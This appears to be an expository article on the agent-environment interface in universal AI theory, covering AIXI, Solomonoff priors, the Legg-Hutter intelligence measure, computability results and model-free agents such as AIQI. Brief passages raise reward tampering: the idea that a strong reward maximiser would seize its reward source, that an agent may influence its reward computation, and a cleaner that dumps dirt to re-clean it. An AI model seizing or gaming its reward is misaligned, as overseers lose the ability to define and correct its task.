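# The agent-environment interface in theories of universal intelligence, and what it implies for safety

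## Agents, environments and the line between them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, and its environment is everything else. The agent sends actions to the environment, and whatever the environment sends back is called a percept. These two channels make up the agent-environment interface. The same description applies to a chess program, a warehouse robot and a program that trades shares.

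Around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter began to turn this diagram into a theory of universal intelligence, which describes mathematically how the best possible agent would behave in a world about which it knows only that some computer program could generate it. The theory centres on AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer can run exactly. Researchers argue from the same few definitions but interpret AIXI differently. Some read it as a definition of general intelligence. Others read it as a warning that a strong enough reward maximiser would seize the source of its reward, and still others object that a real agent can't be cleanly separated from the world that contains it.

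### The textbook agent

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot may have cameras as sensors and motors as actuators, while a software agent receives keystrokes, files and network packets as input and acts by writing files and sending packets. A percept is the agent's input at a given instant, and the percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far. The agent's choice of action may depend on the entire percept sequence, but not on anything it hasn't perceived.

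Russell and Norvig then distinguish the agent function from the agent program. The function is a mathematical object, a table that pairs every possible percept sequence with an action. The program runs on a physical machine and produces those actions. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether there is dirt there, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One agent function has it suck when the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. The table for this function is infinite because percept sequences can always get longer, but a three-line program can produce the same actions. For a less trivial task, no table would fit in the universe. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for chess would have at least 10^150 rows, and the table for one hour of driving with a single camera would have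 more than 10^250,000,000,000.

Theories of universal intelligence treat an agent almost entirely as a function that gives the right action after each history, and they leave aside the machine that would have to compute it. Russell and Norvig include the machine in their formula "agent = architecture + program", where the architecture is a computing device with physical sensors and actuators. Much of the later dispute is about what happens when theories of universal intelligence include that device too.

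They also treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. One could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display 4 on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but we would learn little from doing so. If that is right, an analyst draws the line around an agent for a purpose, and has to justify its position by that purpose.

### Where the line runs

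In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did much to establish the field's vocabulary, describe this as a loop. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation and a reward, then picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new situation and a new reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Introductions to the subject still usually start with this loop. Bista (2026), for example, presents it in the opening chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*, long before discussing neural networks or reasoning models.

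Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. This makes the agent much smaller than the word suggests. A robot's motors, joints and sensing hardware usually count as part of the environment, as do an animal's muscles and sense organs. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard problem, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

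Sutton and Barto's rule also places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same metal casing or skull. Their reason is that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to alter it at will. This is a stipulation about how to set up a problem, and it leaves an important gap for safety, because an agent that cannot set its reward at will may still be able to influence it. The rule puts the reward computation in the environment, which the agent's actions can affect.

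Russell and Norvig instead judge an agent by a performance measure, which a designer defines over the states of the environment. They warn against defining it over the agent's own opinion of its performance, since an agent could then achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself. A measure over the environment can fail too. For example, a cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it removes does best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Reward in reinforcement learning lies somewhere between a measure over the environment and the agent's own opinion. It comes from outside the agent, as a performance measure should, but the agent by definition maximises the number that reaches it, even if that number stops matching the state of the floor.

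The boundary can also move. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, the torques where the tyres meet the road, or the choice of where to go. A single robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary, so a high-level planner's decisions are part of the situation that a low-level controller faces. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that even the split between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow.

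Where the line between agent and environment is drawn changes what counts as the best possible agent, even when the physical setup stays the same. Imagine a robot that gets a reward of 1 for pressing the left of two buttons and 0 for pressing the right, and whose hand slips to the wrong button once in ten attempts. If the slip counts as part of the environment, the best policy averages 0.9. If the agent includes the hand, so that the press itself is the action, the best policy never presses the wrong button and averages 1.

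### Histories, policies and values

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a compact version of the formal model, based largely on Hutter's. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a robot, the action might be a set of motor commands and the observation might be camera data, while the reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the full record of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and $h_{<t}$ denotes the history before step $t$.

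A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives a probability for each action after every possible history. It generalises Russell and Norvig's agent function, and most of the theory does not distinguish between an agent and its policy. An environment, $\nu$, is the matching rule on the other side: given a history and the agent's latest action, it gives a probability for each percept. Put a policy and an environment together and they fix the probability of every history:

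$$\nu^{\pi}(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

Each step contributes one term for what the agent does and one for what the environment returns. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, regroup the product so that all the policy terms are in one factor and all the environment terms are in another. This factorisation expresses the line between agent and world mathematically. The environment terms contain the agent's actions but never its policy, so the formula has no natural place for a world that reacts to the agent's source code, for example by scanning its memory and responding to a plan the agent has not yet carried out.

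The last step is to rank policies. Adding up rewards over an endless future can give an infinite total, so theorists multiply the reward at step $k$ by a discount $\gamma_k$, chosen so that the discounts have a finite sum. The most common choice is the geometric discount $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, 99 per cent of the remaining weight falls within the next 459 steps, and this effective horizon stays the same however old the agent is. Under $\gamma_k=k^{-2}$, the agent looks further ahead the longer it has lived. With a finite horizon, it ignores all rewards after a set date. In all these cases, the weight the agent gives to the reward at step $k$ stays the same as time passes.

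The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect from now on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\middle|\;h_{<t}\right],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all futures, weighted by the probabilities in the previous formula. If the rewards are between 0 and 1, dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 as well. A policy certain to earn a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. A policy is optimal for $\nu$ if no other policy has a higher value.

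### When the whole past matters

Most practical reinforcement learning adds a strong simplification. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action:

$$\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\nu(e_t\mid o_{t-1}a_t).$$

The rest of the history adds nothing, so people call the observation a state. Sutton and Barto illustrate the idea with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. If it searches on a low battery, it may run flat and need rescuing, in which case it receives a reward of −3. The robot can choose well knowing only its current battery level, without remembering what it did earlier.

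In ordinary life, the current percept often leaves out information the agent needs. In Leike's example, a shopper at the supermarket has to remember what to buy because the empty shelves at home are out of sight. A partially observable MDP covers such cases by adding a hidden state that follows the Markov rule, with percepts that give only incomplete evidence about it. In general reinforcement learning, the setting of AIXI, the number of hidden states may be infinite, and the next percept may depend on anything that has happened so far.

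Treating the entire history as the state makes the general case Markov, but this helps little, because the standard algorithms for MDPs learn by visiting each state many times. A history only grows, so no such state ever recurs.

The general setting also drops ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake. A program that loses an Atari game can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing from it. Losing ergodicity is a bigger problem for the theory of learning than losing the Markov property, because an agent can safely try something only if it can undo the result.

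Leike also notes an asymmetry in the MDP framework, which requires the agent to be more powerful than its environment. A learning agent's next action depends on its long experience, so a learning agent is never Markov. If two learning agents each model the other as an MDP, both models are therefore wrong.

### What the picture takes for granted

Leike lists three technical conditions as implicit assumptions: the discount function is computable, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the sets of actions and percepts are both finite. Bounded rewards and a summable discount keep values finite. Finite action and percept sets allow only finitely many distinct deterministic policies over any fixed number of steps. Tor Lattimore and Hutter used these properties to prove that every environment has an optimal deterministic policy, whereas without such conditions a best possible agent might not exist.

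The reward range of 0 to 1 looks arbitrary but is mostly harmless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the optimal policies. Leike notes that this holds provided the environment's probabilities add up to one, which they sometimes do not in the universal theory.

The deeper assumptions are structural, and most of them are visible in Leike's diagram of what the thesis calls the dualistic model. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) makes them especially concrete by modelling both the agent and the environment as Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard idealised computer, a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. The machines share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on the other, which the agent reads. This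 arrangement rests on the following assumptions.

- Agent and environment are separate. Besides the shared tapes each machine has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. Nothing in the environment can read the agent's memory, edit its program or switch it off, and the agent cannot reach into the environment's workings except through its actions.
- The channels are fixed. The agent starts with a set of possible actions and a set of possible percepts and keeps them for good. If a robot's camera breaks, the formalism records a run of blank images. It has no way to record that the input channel itself has gone.
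- The two sides take turns. The environment waits while the agent computes, however long that takes, so thinking costs nothing. Leike defends the division into steps by pointing out that a robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies in any case, but this does not address the cost of thinking, which the thesis sets aside on purpose.
- Reward comes from outside. Leike says that the origin of the signal is of no concern to the theory. Hutter notices that his two machines are perfectly symmetrical until reward enters, and explains the asymmetry by the role he expects people to play: they will be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".
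- The true environment is among those that the agent considers possible. Statisticians call this the realizable case. In the universal theory the candidates are all the computable environments, and Leike argues that this is a weak demand, since the current theories of physics are computable and a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

How well these assumptions hold depends on the agent. Leike judges the dualistic model accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games, but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of their environment and run on hardware inside it. Work on embedded agency starts from this observation. The argument from physics is also weaker than it looks. Even if the universe is computable, the agent's environment may not be a computable process, because it may contain and respond to the agent, and the ideal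 agent of this theory is not computable.

### Programs as hypotheses

An agent that does not know its environment has to act on beliefs about it. The Bayesian recipe is to list the candidate environments, give each a positive weight, and predict with the weighted average. For a list of environments $\nu$ with weights $w(\nu)$, the average is a mixture:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t}).$$

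Here $e_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ percepts, and the double bar marks the actions as given, since the environment does not choose them. The mixture has a useful property called dominance, which means that $\xi$ gives any sequence of percepts at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. If $\nu$ is the true environment, the mixture therefore underestimates the probability of the percepts by at most a fixed factor, however much data arrives.

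That leaves two choices, which candidates to list and how to weight them. Ray Solomonoff made both in 1964 for the simpler problem of predicting a sequence of symbols without acting. His list contains every computable candidate, and his weights favour short programs.

The construction starts from a universal Turing machine, which can imitate every other Turing machine. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains that for each machine $T$, some prefix added before $T$'s input makes the universal machine behave as $T$ would. The prefix acts as a program, and its length in bits measures how complicated $T$ is to describe. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity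 near a million bits, since no program much shorter than the record can print it.

Solomonoff's prior needs a slightly special kind of machine. A monotone machine, in the description given in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), reads its input tape in one direction only and writes its output tape in one direction only, with a separate tape for working. It can add to its output but can never take anything back. Now fill the input tape by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string $x$. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still defines it this way. Since a particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, one can also write

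$$M(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over the shortest inputs $p$ that make the machine print something starting with $x$, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. No program that fits the data drops out altogether.

This is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weighted average over hypotheses. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows in a lemma that each monotone machine, fed with coin tosses, corresponds to one member of a broad class of probability-like functions, and that each member of that class comes from some machine. Summing over programs therefore amounts to mixing over hypotheses, with weights of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of hypothesis $\nu$. Dominance then gives strong guarantees. If a program of $\ell$ bits generates an endless sequence, Leike's bound limits the total number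 of wrong predictions by Solomonoff's method to about $1.4\,\ell$. For a 1,000-bit law of nature, that is at most about 1,400 mistakes. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, but switching machines changes them by at most a constant.

The functions in this class are only "probability-like" because some probability goes missing. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* attributes this to programs that print $x$ and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Suppose the coin tosses that make the machine print a 1 first have a total probability of 0.4. After that 1, the machine prints another 1 with probability 1/2, a 0 with probability 1/4, and nothing more with probability 1/4. Then $M(1)=0.4$, while $M(11)=0.2$ and $M(10)=0.1$. The two continuations add up to 0.3, and the missing 0.1 is the semimeasure loss. A semimeasure is a function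 whose parts may sum to less than the whole in this way.

Mathematicians cannot simply remove the silent programs, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a running program will ever print again. A computer can instead run all programs side by side for longer and longer and add up the weights of those that have printed $x$ so far. The total rises towards $M(x)$, but the computer cannot determine how large the remaining gap is. To deal with the silent programs, Solomonoff rescaled the predictions at each step so that they sum to one. In the example, the chances of a 1 and a 0 become 2/3 and 1/3.

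To extend this to agents, theorists let the candidate programs also read the agent's actions. No percept may depend on a later action. The prior then covers every computable environment, and AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the resulting mixture.

### Two buttons, two hypotheses

Suppose an agent faces two buttons, left and right, and after each press it receives a reward of 0 or 1 and no other observation. It considers only two hypotheses. Under the "coin" hypothesis, each button gives a reward of 1 with probability one half. Under the "left-only" hypothesis, the left button always gives 1 and the right button always gives 0. Suppose the programs for these hypotheses are 3 and 5 bits long, though real programs would be longer. Their weights are then $2^{-3}=1/8$ and $2^{-5}=1/32$, which sum to only 5/32 because the full prior would give the rest to other programs and to the possibility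 of no output. Dividing each weight by 5/32 gives 0.8 for the coin hypothesis and 0.2 for the left-only hypothesis.

The agent presses left and receives a 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's share by the probability that it gave to this result, then rescales:

| | Coin | Left-pays |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Share before the press | 0.8 | 0.2 |
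| Probability of a 1 after pressing left | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share × probability | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Share after the press | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Before the press, the mixture assigned a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 to the left button returning a 1. After the button returned a 1, the probability of a 1 on the next press is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 for the left button and 1/3 for the right. If the left button had returned a 0, the probability of the left-pays hypothesis would have dropped to zero and stayed there whatever happened later.

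The odds start at 4 to 1 in favor of the coin hypothesis because its program is two bits shorter. Each win on the left button halves them, first to 2 to 1 and then to even, and a third win puts the longer program ahead. One correctly predicted coin toss is therefore enough evidence to offset one extra bit of program length.

The same numbers determine the value of each policy. Always pressing left is worth 0.5 in the coin world and 1 in the left-pays world, so its initial value in the mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Always pressing right is worth 0.4. An agent that maximises value in the mixture therefore presses left from the start, even though it considers the coin world, where the choice makes no difference, four times as likely as the left-pays world.

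The update does not depend on the policy that chose the action. If the agent picked its button by tossing its own coin, the probability of the history includes a factor of one half for the choice of the left button. That factor is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels when the shares are rescaled. Each hypothesis describes only the environment, so the agent learns from what the button returned but not from its own choice of button.

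## The view that a universal agent defines general intelligence

The agent with two buttons updated its beliefs and then pressed the button with the higher expected reward. AIXI does the same, but it considers every computable environment and its plans can cover a whole lifetime. Hutter, Shane Legg and several of their colleagues think AIXI defines general intelligence, and that every real system falls somewhere on a scale with AIXI at the top.

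### Why define intelligence this way

Hutter argues that a program with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess by searching the whole game tree, but still couldn't drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has written down exactly what it would have to compute. He concludes that the AI problem lacks a definition, and proposes AIXI as a candidate.

Defining general intelligence by a universal agent requires reducing the many things people call intelligence to one. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) claims that most of them, perhaps all, amount to pursuing a goal, and that one can write any goal as a quantity to maximise. AIXI has planning and learning from experience built in, but creativity and logical reasoning would have to emerge because they help the agent collect reward. Hutter admits that most of these claims still need proof. He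 defends the idea that one line of mathematics could produce so much by pointing out that the rule $z\to z^2+c$ generates endlessly intricate fractals.

### Building the equation

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment $\mu$ and will live for $m$ steps. At the last step it should take the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it has to consider every percept that each action might bring, and the best last action after each of those percepts. The value of its best plan for the final two steps is

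$$\max_{a_{m-1}}\sum_{e_{m-1}}\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_{m-1}+r_m)\;\mu(e_{m-1}e_m\mid h_{<m-1}\,a_{m-1}a_m).$$

Each maximum represents a choice by the agent, and each sum averages over what the environment might do. Computer scientists call this alternation expectimax. It resembles the search in a chess program, with chance in place of the opponent.

AIXI does not know $\mu$, so Hutter puts the universal mixture in its place. Each candidate environment is now a program $q$, with the usual weight $2^{-|q|}$, which a universal machine $U$ runs on the agent's actions to produce percepts. At step $k$ AIXI chooses

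$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-|q|}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is over the programs that reproduce everything the agent has perceived so far and also print the imagined future $e_k\ldots e_m$. The agent learns only by eliminating programs that get any past percept wrong. The bracket adds up the rewards in that imagined future. The agent evaluates the remaining sums and maxima from the last step back to the present, then takes only the first action of the resulting plan. It repeats the calculation after the next real percept.

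As with Solomonoff's prior, a mixture of deterministic programs also covers noisy environments. The weights no longer add up to one after programs drop out, but rescaling them would multiply every action's value by the same number, so it wouldn't change which one the agent chooses.

The horizon $m$ is the remaining free choice, and Hutter calls it the only significant arbitrariness in the model. A chess player rewarded only for winning learns nothing useful by looking one move ahead, since almost every move earns zero. A longer horizon fixes this, but for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Discounting rewards over an endless future avoids a fixed cut-off, though someone still has to choose the discount.

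### When a test is worth its cost

In the two-button example, the left button was at least as good as the right under both hypotheses, so the agent had no reason to experiment. A second version of the example keeps the starting shares of 0.8 and 0.2 but changes what the hypotheses predict. Under both of them, the left button gives a reward of 1 half the time. Under the shorter program the right button never gives a reward, while under the longer one it always gives a reward of 1.

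For a single press, left is worth 0.5 and right only 0.2. But pressing right also settles which hypothesis is true. If it pays, the agent can press right for the rest of its life and collect 1 each time. If it doesn't, the agent returns to the left button, having lost one press. With $n$ presses remaining, testing first is worth

$$0.2\,n+0.8\times0.5\,(n-1)=0.6\,n-0.4,$$

compared with $0.5\,n$ for always pressing left.

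| Presses remaining | Always left | Right once, then the better button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 11.6 |

With five or more presses, testing the right button first gives a higher expected total reward than always pressing left. This depends on the order of the maxima and sums in AIXI's formula. The second maximum comes after the first sum, so the second press can depend on the result of the first. If the agent had to fix its whole sequence of presses in advance, each press of the right button would add 0.2 on average and each press of the left 0.5, so always pressing left would be best for any number of presses.

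AIXI gets no bonus for novelty. It explores when the expected reward from the information is greater than the reward it gives up by exploring, and whether it explores enough depends on the prior.

### A score for every agent

The equation describes one agent, but a definition of intelligence should also rank the others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turn it into a formula:

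$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in $\mu$.

The cap on total reward takes the place of a discount. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at 0.2 and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first has about 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 steps the first has about 900 and the explorer has 936. Which agent is better depends on how much one values the distant future, so each discount rate would define a different measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure, so they made the timing of rewards part of each environment's definition.

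The weights express Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and continues with 58. Because 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, Legg and Hutter infer that preferring simple explanations is part of what we mean by intelligence. They weight environments by complexity, not difficulty. Even a very complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

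Legg and Hutter check the measure on a few simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's Deep Blue plays chess superbly but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight in the measure. It therefore ranks below a crude learner that records which action tends to bring a reward after each observation. Looking ahead raises the score further. In one test environment, an agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger one by sliding down. Over two steps, climbing earns more than five times as much as resting. A learner that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom except when it climbs by chance, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs.

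AIXI gets the highest possible score, and the reason is short. Expected reward is an average, so the value of a policy in a mixture of environments equals the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}=\sum_{\mu}w(\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

If the environments and weights are the same, the right-hand side is $\Upsilon(\pi)$. AIXI maximises the left-hand side by definition, so it also maximises $\Upsilon$. In the original two-button example, the value of 0.6 for always pressing left was a Legg-Hutter score for a universe with only two environments.

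AIXI's top score therefore isn't evidence that the measure is right. Legg and Hutter say they derived $\Upsilon$ from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. Support for the measure has to come from the informal definition and from sensible rankings of lower-scoring agents.

Occam's razor is the easiest part of the definition to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to the razor. The weights have to be unequal, because equal positive weights over infinitely many environments have no finite total. But that doesn't show that they should favour simplicity, since many other sets of weights also have a finite total.

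Another objection is that real intelligence means doing well with limited time and memory, which the measure ignores. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate virtue that is important for engineers. This is a good argument against making efficiency part of the definition, but it gives less support to the idea that an agent with infinite resources is a useful guide to finite ones.

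The measure is not a practical test either, because no program can compute $K(\mu)$. Legg and Hutter compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a usable test from the definition in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### What the theorems establish

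AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, meaning that no agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior. Another agent may still do better in any particular environment. For example, a program written for chess will beat AIXI at chess while AIXI is still learning the rules.

Hutter also proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, since every weight is positive, but AIXI already has the highest average. Hutter regards Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement for an optimal agent. Leike later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so meeting this requirement there does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

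If the true environment $\mu$ is computable, the mixture's prediction of the next percept converges to the true probability with probability one. In the simpler case of predicting a binary sequence, the total expected squared error over all time is at most about $0.35\,K(\mu)$, plus a constant. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. Hutter shows that the total is also finite for an agent.

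The guarantee covers only the history the agent experiences. An agent that only ever presses the left button can predict that button's effects perfectly and stay wrong about the right button forever. Good predictions therefore don't ensure good actions, because choosing well depends on knowing what the alternatives would have led to.

Hutter's heaven-and-hell example shows that no theorem could close this gap completely. The agent's first action takes it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. In one environment action 1 leads to heaven, and in another action 0 does. Whichever action an uninformed agent picks, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments, so no agent can come close to the best possible total reward in both.

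The strongest positive result is therefore conditional. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible in each of them. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, so is the Bayesian agent whose mixture covers that class. Suitable classes include repeated games, classification tasks and ergodic MDPs, in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. Legg and Hutter take the result to mean that AIXI itself becomes optimal wherever a general agent can. Hutter's own account is narrower, because it gives each class its own Bayesian agent with a mixture over that class, whereas AIXI uses the same mixture for every class.

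Learning to act can also be far slower than learning to predict. Suppose exactly one of about a million codes opens a lock, and trying a wrong code reveals only that it is wrong. The right code takes about 20 bits to describe. A predictor shown a sequence generated by a 20-bit program makes at most about 28 mistakes, but an agent at the lock may need nearly a million attempts. Hutter uses a similar puzzle to show that no useful bound for agents can depend on complexity alone. He accordingly presents the statement that AIXI is "universally optimal" as a claim, without proof.

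### How far beyond computation AIXI lies

No computer can run AIXI, whatever universal machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this by contradiction. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's actions. One could then write an environment that runs the same program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. This environment would be computable, so AIXI's mixture would give it some positive weight $w$. As AIXI followed its own policy and received no reward, its estimated value would eventually fall below $w$. But departing from the policy would be worth at least $w$, because the environment would still have at least that much weight and would give a reward of 1 at every later step. An optimal agent would therefore depart, which contradicts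 the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

Some incomputable functions are further from being computable than others. A function is limit computable if some program can print guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no amount of computing would bring researchers closer to it. Hutter's 2012 overview had described AIXI as limit computable, but Leike and Hutter later found two obstacles to that.

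Ties are one obstacle to computing the best action. If two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but a computer refining its estimates may never determine that they are equal. Accepting any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best removes this problem.

The other comes from semimeasure loss, the probability that a program stops producing percepts. The usual definition of value for an infinite horizon counted only the rewards in futures that never end. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and then zeros forever, an agent using that definition takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines even a nearly optimal agent of this kind is not limit computable. They then count rewards as they arrive, whether or not the environment later ends, which makes a nearly optimal version of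 AIXI limit computable even with an infinite horizon.

An agent that is only limit computable is still far from practical. Hutter constructed a computable variant, AIXItl, which outperforms every agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most time $t$ per step. Its computing time grows as $t\cdot2^{l}$, and $2^{l}$ is about $10^{30}$ for programs of only 100 bits. A cruder approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the mixture over all programs with a method from data compression and samples possible futures instead of listing them all. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

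### Universal agents that do not plan

Two newer agent designs weaken the idea that general intelligence needs a world model. The idea was natural because AIXI chooses actions by using a world model to work through every possible future, and for a long time all the other agents with comparable guarantees relied on one too.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the mixture over environments but drops the search for the best plan. It adds a mixture over policies to predict its own future behaviour. For each available action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then acted as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Kim and Lee report that the original proof of its optimality rested on unjustified assumptions. They repair the proof by having the agent occasionally act at random, which leaves it permanently slightly short of optimal.

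Their own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), also drops the model of the environment. Q is the usual symbol for the value of taking a given action. AIQI predicts only its return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$.

1. For each action $a$, a Bayesian mixture $\psi$ gives a probability for every possible return $z$.
2. The agent averages them: $\hat Q(h_{<t},a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid h_{<t}a)$.
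3. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest average. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
4. It adds the action and the new percept to its history and starts again.

Because a return becomes known only $H$ steps later, Kim and Lee write a return into the record only once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. They keep $N$ mixtures and rotate through them, so the earlier returns for the mixture in use are always complete.

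It may seem surprising that this leads anywhere near an optimal policy, since the predicted returns reflect the agent's current habits, which may be poor. But choosing the best action given those habits improves them, and the mixtures then learn the returns of the improved behaviour. The random actions matter because without them the agent would have no evidence about actions it had stopped taking. Kim and Lee prove that once the agent makes nearly the best choice at each single step, its shortfall over the whole future is small as well. For any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ and suitable settings, AIQI satisfies

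$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

with probability one in every environment $\nu$ of the class, where $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the best possible value and $\pi$ is AIQI's policy. AIXI itself has no such guarantee for small $\varepsilon$. With a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem's settings have the agent act at random once in 10,000 steps, distinguish 10,000 levels of return, look 917 steps ahead and use 1,307 mixtures.

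The theorem compares AIQI with the best policy from the agent's current position. An agent that is already in hell meets the condition easily, because no policy could do better from there.

AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must give positive weight to the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. This condition is circular, because those probabilities depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the mixtures. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. If the mixtures contain every predictor that can be estimated with such an oracle, and the environment can be estimated with it too, then the mixtures contain the right predictor. AIXI avoids this difficulty because it is defined to compute its best action and never has to predict its own behaviour.

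AIQI also does worse than AIXI when it learns from a history generated by another policy. It then learns how much each action is worth when that policy also chooses the later actions, and it can remain far from optimal even where a self-optimising policy exists.

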